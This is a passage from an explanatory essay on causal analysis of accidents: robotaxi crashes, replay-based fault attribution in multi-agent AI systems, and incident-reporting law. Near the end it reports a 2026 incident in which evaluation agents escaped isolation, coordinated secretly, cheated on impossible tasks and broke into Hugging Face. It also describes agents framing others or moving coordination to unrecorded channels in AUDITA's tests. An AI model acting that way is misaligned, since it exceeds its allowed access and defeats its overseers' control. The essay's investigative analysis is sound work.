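This is a sound objection to stopping too early, but investigators still have to test causal claims. "Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash" is a causal claim, and an easy one to make about any company that has just had an accident. Testing it requires naming something a better-run company would have done differently. The Board found that Uber's managers could review recordings of their drivers but rarely did. If they had checked regularly, they could have discovered a driver's phone habit and either changed it or taken her off the road. This counterfactual is specific enough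 to check against the earlier recordings. A Why-Because graph can include the managers' failure to check as easily as it includes a failed brake.

The farther an investigator goes from the accident, the weaker the conclusion may become. Australia's transport accident investigator accepts a contributing factor if, without it, *another* contributing factor would probably not have occurred. Suppose poor management led to rare checks, rare checks to a driver's phone habit, and the phone habit to a crash, and each link has a 70 per cent chance of being real. All three pass the Australian threshold of 66 per cent. But if the links are independent and there is no other route from management to the crash, the chance that better management would have prevented it is only

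0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

An investigator trying to prevent the next crash can reasonably report such a factor anyway, but the finding does not prove that management caused this crash.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

When the lights changed on Market Street, a robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane both accelerated towards a crosswalk. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk against the signal. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, reconstructed the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on self-driving car safety, combined Exponent's timeline with one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

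| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk; robotaxi at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; robotaxi at 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; robotaxi 21.5 feet from the point of contact, at 18.4 mph |
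| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet |

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have occurred "but for" the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Koopman calls this "narrowly true". The Nissan's impact was a but-for cause of everything that happened to her, but that doesn't settle what the robotaxi added. Her injuries came from the Nissan's impact, the robotaxi's impact and the dragging, and each needs a separate but-for analysis.

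Exponent's analysis gives no sign that the robotaxi contributed to the Nissan's impact with the pedestrian. The robotaxi's software had tracked both and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other. That failure can't have caused the first impact, since a better prediction would not have stopped the Nissan. It could only have affected what the robotaxi did afterwards.

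### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

Exponent attributed the robotaxi's collision with the pedestrian to the Nissan, which had thrown her into the robotaxi's path. It added that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the robotaxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to accept for a computer driver, because Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Nissan had struck her more than two seconds before that.

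The moment she landed in the lane was also 0.78 seconds before the impact. A car that waited for her to land would have had no time to process what it saw, so faster reactions alone would not have been enough. The robotaxi had to anticipate that someone hit by a car a few feet away might end up in front of it, and Exponent listed its failure to do so as a contributing factor. Braking up to half a second earlier might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

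For a human driver the answer was probably different. Exponent assumed that people take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and concluded that a reasonable driver would likely have hit her too. A driver who began reacting when the Nissan struck would have had

2.9 − 0.78 = 2.12 seconds

before it was too late, if he then braked as hard as the robotaxi could. The quickest drivers in Exponent's range would just have managed it, and most would not. Some would not have noticed the Nissan's impact in the first place.

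So the robotaxi's failure to anticipate was a but-for cause of its impact if the baseline is the same car with that failure repaired, but probably not if the baseline is a human driver. Koopman criticises Exponent for switching between these baselines, at one point excusing the car because a human could not have reacted fast enough, while accepting that a robot could have. He also points out that, earlier, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Under California's rules, drivers should slow down for someone in a crosswalk. A car that had slowed for her would have had more room when she landed.

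### Why the robotaxi dragged her

The evidence about the dragging is much clearer. After the impact, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a manoeuvre to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not recognise this because of an error in its map, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

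Exponent called the car's misclassification of the crash as a side collision the "root cause" and the map error a contributing factor. Yet by Exponent's own account, correcting either error would have kept the car still. The car would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the collision correctly, and it would already have been where it was supposed to pull over if the map had been right. Both errors were therefore but-for causes of the dragging, and the counterfactuals provide no basis for ranking one above the other.

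The completeness test also shows that those two errors made the car move only because Cruise had designed it to pull over after some collisions without human approval. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. If it had waited for them, they would probably have kept it where it was. Koopman thinks it should have needed their permission to move. Exponent excluded safety engineering practices from its analysis, which may explain why its list of causes omits this design choice.

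Exponent also ruled out one real and alarming defect as a cause of the dragging. The software had intermittently failed to classify the object in front of it as a pedestrian. But after a collision it treated everything that wasn't a vehicle the same way as a pedestrian, so the correct label would have led to the same manoeuvre. The error that mattered was an inaccurate estimate of where the pedestrian was.

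Here the comparison with a human driver counts against the car, because Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

| Harm | Same car with the relevant defect repaired | Attentive human driver |
|---|---|---|
| The Nissan's impact | Would still have happened | Would still have happened |
| The robotaxi's impact | Avoidable with anticipation | Probably not avoidable |
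| The dragging | Would not have happened | Would not have happened |

Cruise paid for Exponent's findings, which is a reason for caution. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) noted that Exponent was known for working with defendants and that much of its analysis was blacked out. Still, the findings about the dragging are more believable because they are damaging to Cruise. Cruise's public summary was more favorable to the company than Exponent's findings were. In it, Cruise wrote that the robotaxi "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian and left out Exponent's finding about the lack of anticipation. Cruise did report the side-collision error and the map error, and by then it had recalled 950 vehicles to update their software.

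### Rerunning a crash with a simulated driver

Exponent used reaction times from published research to compare the robotaxi with a human driver. Counterfactual simulation is a more elaborate version of this comparison. Engineers reconstruct everyone's movements from the logs, replace the automated car's responses with those of a model driver, and compute what would have happened.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a model called NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) explains that the model's response time starts when events violate the driver's expectations. It is shorter when the surprise is sudden, as when the car in front brakes hard, and longer when the danger builds up slowly. The model driver then brakes or swerves. In reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, it prevented 62.5 per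 cent of the collisions in which a conflict had already begun, while Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent.

Waymo compares its cars with a driver who never gets tired or looks away. That is a demanding standard, and Waymo deserves some credit for not choosing drunk or distracted people as the comparison. But according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo's engineers set how strict the standard is by choosing the driver's response time, much as one might pick a faster or slower percentile of human drivers.

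A simulation of this kind is hard to check because a real crash happens only once. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) avoided this problem by staging 186 cases in a driving simulator, where researchers could rerun the same world with a different action and record the actual outcome. Real road users might also have behaved differently if the car had. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, found that no current approach to learning traffic behaviour from recorded driving offers a principled guarantee about how they would have behaved.

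Simulations can address this uncertainty by varying the other person's behaviour. After the Tempe crash, Volvo, which had built the car, simulated what its emergency braking would have done if Uber had not switched it off during automated driving. In 20 simulations with different versions of Herzberg's movements, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, but a range of outcomes is still more informative than a single number.

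### The child near the school in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that she suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

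The comparison depends on a very small difference in timing. For a car that brakes steadily from speed *v*₀ over a distance *d*, the speed *v* at the end is given by

*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*

where *a* is the rate of braking. If the robotaxi and the modelled human braked equally hard, at about 80 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, the human's higher impact speed corresponds to braking only about a quarter of a second later. That delay is plausible for a person. But a modest change in the model's response time would move the 14 mph figure considerably.

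A slightly lower approach speed would have mattered even more. The braking that slowed the robotaxi from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car approaching at just under 16 mph before it reached the girl, since the square root of 17² − 6² is about 16. This calculation is rough because the published speeds are approximate and it assumes that braking began at the same spot and that she ran the same way. Still, it suggests that approaching 1 or 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision. Waymo's comparison can't show this because it starts both drivers at the same speed.

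Koopman makes a similar objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* The model measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible, not whether a careful driver would already have slowed down near a school at drop-off time. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver might even have taken another route. But his baseline doesn't specify how fast a careful driver would have been going, which makes it easy, with hindsight, to choose a speed just low enough to save the child.

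Waymo built the model, ran it and announced the result within five days of the crash. The model has been peer reviewed, but the company did not release a video. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert in the Key Largo case, told Axios that it should, so that people could see what the girl was doing before she emerged. NHTSA asked Waymo for all its simulations of the incident and its assessment of the causes, but those answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

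NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) addresses a different question from Waymo's. The regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, including whether it kept to the speed limits.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, confirms the approach speed of 17 mph but gives no speed at impact and no comparison with a human driver. The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. NHTSA had described a double-parked SUV, but according to the NTSB, the girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and ran between it and the SUV ahead. A line of cars outside a school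 in the morning is a fairly obvious sign that children may get out.

The NTSB still listed the investigation as ongoing in April 2026 and had not determined a probable cause. It has footage from a school surveillance camera. If the school kept recordings from other mornings, they would show how fast people drive past that queue. Those speeds would be a better basis for a human baseline than Waymo's model or Koopman's careful driver.

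## Finding the responsible component by rerunning the system

A car crash happens only once, so the engineers who studied the Santa Monica collision had to simulate what another driver would have done. But if an AI agent deletes the wrong files, an engineer can often rerun the same software with one thing changed. Engineers call this replay, and it lets them test but-for causation by experiment, provided that the rerun starts from the state the original run was in.

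### Changing one thing

An AI agent usually works in steps. The model writes a message or issues a command, a tool returns a result, and the next step builds on both. To test a suspected flaw, an engineer records these steps, restores the system to the moment before the flaw took effect, changes one message, component or instruction, and lets the system continue. The engineer then compares the new outcome with the old one.

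*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that much of this research uses. An investigator takes a failed run, replaces one action with a correct one that was feasible at the time, keeps everything before it fixed, and reruns the rest. If the task now succeeds, the original action was a "decisive error". The earliest decisive error counts as the root cause. This definition applies the but-for test with a feasible correct action as the counterfactual baseline.

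The change made for a rerun has to match the explanation being tested. Suppose an agent repeats a wrong figure, and an engineer suspects it did so because the figure came from its own earlier reasoning. The engineer could test this by presenting the same figure as a user's message. Deleting the figure would not show whether its source mattered. In an experiment of this kind, described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, models explicitly corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the researchers changed who appeared to have made them.

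The result of a rerun also depends on whether the engineer corrects the agent's record of what happened or the actual state of its environment. If an agent deleted a file and later misreported its contents, correcting the record of the deletion leaves the file missing. To measure the deletion's full effect, the engineer has to restart from a point before it. In another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state each time, but only 36.5 per cent when the agents inherited the code as earlier work had left it.

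Many published explanations of agent failures come from a person or a language model reading the transcript and naming the mistake, without rerunning the system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that reading can't separate a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. One well-known list of failure types includes poor checking of results, but its compilers also often found poor checking in successful runs.

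### Why the answer is a probability

A language model's output is partly random, so a run that failed may succeed the next time even if nobody changes anything. One success after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with this by resampling a step many times and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

Suppose the original system fails in 30 of 100 reruns, and the same system with a repaired instruction fails in 10. If those rates are accurate, the probability that the faulty instruction was a but-for cause of the failure under investigation is at least

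(0.30 − 0.10)/0.30 ≈ 67 per cent

This is the relative-risk formula from the chatbot cases, with a relative risk of 3. It gives a minimum because the repair may also cause a few new failures, in which case it must have prevented more than 20 of the original 30. Replay has an advantage over a study of users because every rerun starts from the same conversation and files, so the figure applies to this case rather than to an average user.

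The rates themselves are uncertain unless the engineer reruns the system many times. The audit system *AUDITA* has a rule for models that nobody can rerun exactly. It reports a cause only if the observed failure rate falls by a chosen margin plus

2√(ln(4/α)/(2*n*))

where *n* is the number of reruns of each version and α is the accepted chance of a false report. With α at 5 per cent and 100 reruns of each version, the second term is almost 30 percentage points, so a fall from 30 to 10 per cent would not qualify. With 1,000 reruns it is about 9 points. The rule is cautious, and other statistical tests need fewer reruns, but a defect that causes harm once in ten thousand runs is expensive to detect with any of them.

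### What exact replay requires

An engineer can avoid some of this uncertainty by reproducing the random choices too. That requires the same model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), the same versions of the tools, and the same seed (the number software uses to generate its random choices). The engineer also has to run the replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because a busy server may change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change one word, after which the rest of the run may diverge. Someone who uses a company's model over the internet usually controls none of this and has to rely on repeated sampling.

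Even a careful engineer can think a replay is exact when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a language model. They restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

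The saved states did not include the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy matched the original. An engineer should therefore first replay the run with no changes and compare it with the original. Comparing only the final scores would have missed the mismatch here, because they were the same in every case.

Exact replay can settle the but-for question for one run, but it provides less evidence of how the defect behaves in general. A dangerous instruction might make no difference with one seed and cause harm with another. An accident investigator needs the result for the run in which the accident happened, while someone deciding whether to release the system also needs to try other seeds.

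### When one fault covers for another

Removing one component at a time is misleading when the remaining ones are enough to cause the same failure. Training data often contains duplicates, for example. If a model reveals a private phone number that appeared in eight copies of a web page, retraining it without one copy will probably change nothing. An engineer who tests each copy this way may conclude that none of them mattered, although removing all eight would have kept the number out of the model.

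Components inside a neural network can also act as backups for one another. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain components copy the name "Mary" into the answer. When the researchers disabled these components, others that had been doing little began copying the name instead. These backups resemble the supervisor who shoots only if the trainee assassin does not. Because of them, the effect of disabling the main components understates what those components did. An engineer can correct for this by holding the backups at their original level of activity, which is the freezing step in the Halpern–Pearl definition.

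Several agents in a team can also make the same error. Suppose three copies of a model each solve a sum and a fourth agent accepts the majority answer. If all three make the same mistake, correcting any one leaves two wrong votes, so none of the three mistakes is a but-for cause. Replacing one solver with another copy of the same model may not correct even one vote.

Changing several things together can address this problem, but ten suspected faults can be present or absent in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and every extra fault doubles the number. It takes fewer runs to remove each fault alone, then repair everything and put each fault back alone. This finds faults that were necessary and faults that were enough by themselves. It misses the three solvers' mistakes, because correcting one doesn't help and putting one back into a correct team does no damage.

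Some researchers use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much difference each fault makes when it is added, across every possible order of adding the faults. The shares add up to 1, but they don't distinguish between cases where either of two faults was enough to cause the harm and cases where both were needed, because each fault gets 1/2 either way. Degrees of responsibility do distinguish them, giving each fault 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

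Removing faults also can't show which of two faults caused the damage when either would have been enough to cause it. Wright raised this objection to Stapleton's test. The engineer therefore still needs a record of what happened first.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained about poor answers. The company found three bugs in the infrastructure running its models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Two of them affected Claude Sonnet 4. The company's notes, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic status* (2025), date one bug from August 5 to September 4 and the other from August 26 to September 5. The two overlapped for about ten days.

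While both bugs were active, the number of complaints would have been a poor guide to whether a repair worked. Fixing one bug would have left the bad answers caused by the other, and an engineer might have wrongly concluded that the fixed bug was harmless. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the company identified the root causes and mitigated each one.

Two bugs can be active on the same dates and still overdetermine few individual answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one bug spoiled 2 per cent of requests and the other independently spoiled 1 per cent. Both would have hit only 2 requests in 10,000, less than 1 per cent of the spoiled answers. Nearly every spoiled answer would have had one bug as a but-for cause, even if the user could not tell which. Anthropic ran Claude on three hardware platforms, so a log of which machines handled a request might have narrowed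 down the cause.

Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's statement that the problems users reported "were due to infrastructure bugs alone", made in denying that it lowers quality when demand is high. The bugs may well explain the rise in complaints, but Claude also makes mistakes when nothing is broken. To blame a bug for a particular bad answer, someone would have to rerun the request repeatedly on a repaired system and see how often the answer was still bad.

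### Who&When: naming the agent and the step

When several agents work together and fail at a task, an engineer wants to know which one to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for identifying that agent automatically. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it contains 184 logs of failed tasks, 126 from systems assembled by a program and 58 from a system built by hand. Human experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure, the step where it went wrong and the reason.

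The best early methods, which had a language model read the log, identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. By October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had reached 72.3 per cent for the agent and 52.7 per cent for the step.

One method uses a language model to identify which steps used information from earlier ones, and then to trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings. A second agent compared the table with another ranking but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. The method traced the error to the second agent because the table that agent had received was correct.

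Scores are higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose makers replay a run up to a chosen point and insert one error. Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3 per cent of a sample of 300 text runs. Jin and colleagues trained a small model on the internal activity of a larger model as the larger one read the logs. Their method reached 91.4 per cent after training on other runs from the same benchmark, but scored 45.4 and 33.3 per cent on the two parts of the original Who&When.

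Part of the gap comes from the benchmarks themselves. In Jin and colleagues' tests, picking a step at random was right about 26 per cent of the time on Who&When Pro but 6 per cent on the hand-built part of Who&When. Inserting one error also gives each failure a single known cause, while a failure in ordinary use need not have exactly one.

The definition of a decisive error doesn't work well for such failures. If either of two errors was enough to cause the failure, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, so the experts have no decisive error to label. If both errors were needed, both are decisive, and under the definition the earlier one is chosen for no causal reason. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity with a benchmark that records several expert perspectives.

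No one can rerun the original Who&When logs, so methods that read them have to infer what would have happened if a step had been different. A high score shows that a method agrees with experts who worked from the same logs. Such a method is still useful to an engineer with a thousand steps to search, because it suggests where to start a replay.

### AUDITA: checking, grading and rerunning

*AUDITA* (Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen, Duke University, 2026) combines replay with the formal theory of causation. It requires every agent to sign its messages, cite the messages it is acting on and state the intended effect of each command. The system then analyses a harm in three stages.

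1. It checks whether each command's effect arrived. If a robot's motor was locked, an order to speed up had no effect, and the system drops that order from the list of possible causes.
2. It grades the remaining candidates by degree of responsibility, using the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition.
3. It reruns the episode with each proposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.

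The first stage handles preemption much as Wright did when he required the poisoning to run to completion. The third stage makes the system more likely to miss a cause than to identify a false one.

Du and Chen prove that the second stage matches the NESS test in simple (monotone) models. Their proof lists every minimal set of actual facts that was enough for the harm. Preventing the harm requires changing at least one fact in each set, and the minimal groups of facts that would have to change are the Halpern–Pearl causes. For the missed flag and the unopened list, the sets are {A} and {R}, so both failures must be corrected to prevent the harm. If the radiologist reads every scan, the only set is {A, R}, and correcting either failure is enough.

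No set on the list contains another, so for any chosen set, each of the others includes at least one fact outside it. Changing those outside facts breaks all the other sets and leaves the chosen set intact. Changing any fact in the chosen set then breaks that set too. Every fact that passes the NESS test is therefore part of some Halpern–Pearl cause, and vice versa.

*AUDITA* checks for blame as well as causation. It counts an agent as culpable only if the agent breached a declared duty and helped cause the harm. Without the duty requirement, a malicious agent could frame an innocent one by doing damage only when the innocent agent's message appears, which makes that message a genuine but-for cause. In 600 simulated incidents, attacks of this general kind always raised the innocent agent's degree of responsibility to 1, but the system never found it culpable.

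### What AUDITA's scores measure

Du and Chen tested the system on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner set up the task, three solvers worked on it, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers inserted errors and collected three batches of failures. Joint causes accounted for 56 of 57 failures in one batch, 43 of 47 in another and 39 of 41 in the third. The paper gives the range as 95–98 per cent, though 43 of 47 is about 91 per cent.

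Most of these joint causes consisted of a solver's mistake and the aggregator's failure to perform its function. Correcting either would typically have prevented the wrong answer, so both were but-for causes, and the failures were not overdetermined. Such cases are a problem for methods that must name one responsible component, though the but-for test can handle them.

The researchers measured error by adding up the differences between the responsibility each method assigned and the "true" responsibility.

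| Method | Error on the mathematics failures |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one thing at a time | 0.408 |
| *AUDITA* without the duty check | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| *AUDITA*, given the correct answers | 0.170 |
| *AUDITA*, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The "true" responsibility comes from Du and Chen's own definition, under which an agent that caused a harm without breaching a duty has none. This is why the system did slightly better without the correct answers. When it had them, it sometimes blamed a solver that had followed every rule but made an honest mistake, and such a solver isn't responsible under the definition. The definition also explains much of the lead over other methods, since without the duty check *AUDITA* did no better than a method that changes one thing at a time.

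In a second benchmark of simulated robot accidents, the system's error was 0.000 on every type of accident, including overdetermined ones. A separate program calculated the correct results by rerunning the simulated world, so the scores are good evidence that the software computes its definition correctly, though they can't show that the definition is right. When the researchers changed only the standard of duty, findings of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases while the causal results stayed the same.

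The next result depends less on the definition. In 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, *AUDITA* identified no agent as responsible. Language models that read the logs identified one in every run, even though the instructions allowed "NONE" as an answer. The main model in these tests, Qwen2.5-72B, is old, and newer ones may do better. Investigators should still be wary of any method that has never returned an empty result.

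Du and Chen based their accident types on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from US safety agencies, and found no overdetermined case among them. Wherever several things had gone wrong, the harm would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Overdetermination may be rare in factories, or investigators who use the but-for test may leave redundant causes out of their reports.

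The system can only analyse what it records. When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination to an unrecorded channel, the system could no longer detect some of the responsibility, but it did not shift it onto others. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, it performed about as well as a language model reading them.

### Seven hundred agents and one model

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined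 the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

If someone had stopped one of those 700 agents, the others would probably have carried on. Suppose any 100 of them would have been enough for the attack and all contributed equally. Stopping one agent would then make a difference only if 600 others were already absent, so each agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/601. A list of 700 such fractions would not help anyone prevent another attack.

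The agents did not contribute equally. One set up the main message board, and another coordinated much of the work, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Removing either might have changed the course of events. But the agent that set up the main board was probably replaceable. Agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a still earlier one that the company had unknowingly cleared while repairing its systems in early July.

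Most of the activity came from copies of one internal model, so an investigator can ask about the model instead of any single copy. Let M be a flaw in the model that makes its copies willing to join an attack. Correcting one agent leaves 699 others, but removing the flaw by setting M to 0 changes every copy at once. The flaw can therefore be a but-for cause of the break-in even if no individual agent was. Similarly, the decision to include the web page with the phone number in the training data was necessary, even though no single copy of the page was.

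Investigators can also test the shared setup. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had been solved by none of its models before the incident, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe agents with impossible tasks looking for ways to cheat. If the attack needed tasks like these, a model that would break rules to complete them, and a way for agents to communicate, then each was a but-for cause. That would fit OpenAI's conclusion, reported by CyberScoop, that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

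The result depends on how broadly one describes the shared cause. The agents rebuilt a message board after losing the earlier one, so no particular board seems to have been necessary, though some means of communicating may have been. A flaw in the internal model might also be too narrow a description, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, took part too. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, agents blocked from one route may simply find another.

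OpenAI could test these explanations by rerunning the evaluation on a sealed network with a simulated outside world. It could replace the impossible tasks in one set of runs and retrain the model in another, then count how often the agents organised an attack in each. A single run would prove little, because a chance discovery by one agent can affect hundreds of others. Cancelling the evaluation would also have prevented the break-in, but knowing this wouldn't help OpenAI decide whether to repair the tasks, the network or the model.

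## What causal link an incident report requires

Regulators often learn of a crash or system failure only because a law obliges the company to report it, and the company usually has to decide whether to report within days, before anyone has investigated. The causal link that the law requires therefore affects which harms get investigated. Some rules require a report whenever an AI system was running at the time of the harm, while others require one only if the system contributed to the harm or caused it.

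### Crashes with the system switched on

The US crash-reporting order for automated driving, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has the weakest trigger. It covers both robotaxis and driver assistance such as Autopilot. A company must report a crash within five days if the crash was serious enough and the system was "engaged" at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash is serious enough if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag going off, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian or cyclist. "Engaged" also includes a driver's rejected attempt to switch the system on.

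A company's duty to report a crash doesn't depend on whether it thinks the system made any difference. A crash like the one in Key Largo would be reportable today even if George McGee would also have crashed in another car.

The reporting requirement uses causal wording only for cars that hit nothing. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and another car swerves into a wall, the robotaxi counts as involved if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to that impact. An allegation is enough, and the company can't delay its report until it has verified the facts.

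The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, has a similarly low standard for causation. It accepts an alleged harm or near miss in which an AI system is "implicated". Nobody has to submit incidents, so the database will probably miss a death that isn't reported in the news.

### Devices that may have contributed

US medical device rules require a maker to report when its device may have "caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this phrase to cover any case in which the device "may have been a factor", including harms that result from poor design or user error. A maker therefore can't avoid reporting just by blaming the user.

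The maker need not report if it has information from which a doctor or another qualified person could reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the harm. Under the rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, which should make a cautious company more willing to file one. Makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

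### "Directly or indirectly" in the OECD definition and the EU AI Act

The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The word "use" makes the definition quite broad. It can cover a death that results from a hospital's decision to rely on a tool's list, even if the tool worked as designed.

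The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or certain other outcomes. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a compliance vendor's guide, gives the example of a physician who acts on an AI system's wrong analysis of a medical case. The system's output indirectly causes the harm, even though the physician makes the final decision.

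Under *Article 73* of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any event within 15 days. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough and the limit is ten days. Both limits run from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. This is slightly circular, because an incident is serious only if the system led to the harm, so a provider convinced that its system did not may think neither time limit began to run.

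For AI medical devices, the Act as passed in 2024 limits Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves deaths and injuries to the EU's medical device rules. Those rules set a similar test, requiring a report when a causal relationship is "reasonably possible".

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission took comments on the draft until November 2025 and planned a final version that would apply from 2 August 2026.

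By then the EU had postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the regulation postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for one large group of high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date may well be unchanged. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so companies may have little to report under it until December 2027.

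A separate article, unaffected by the delay, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. In October 2026, Euronews described incidents at AI labs as the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required the report OpenAI filed (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

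The agents clearly carried out the break-in, but to decide whether an incident like that is reportable, a company must still determine whether the damage was one of the outcomes on the Act's list.

### CSET's link to the system's behaviour

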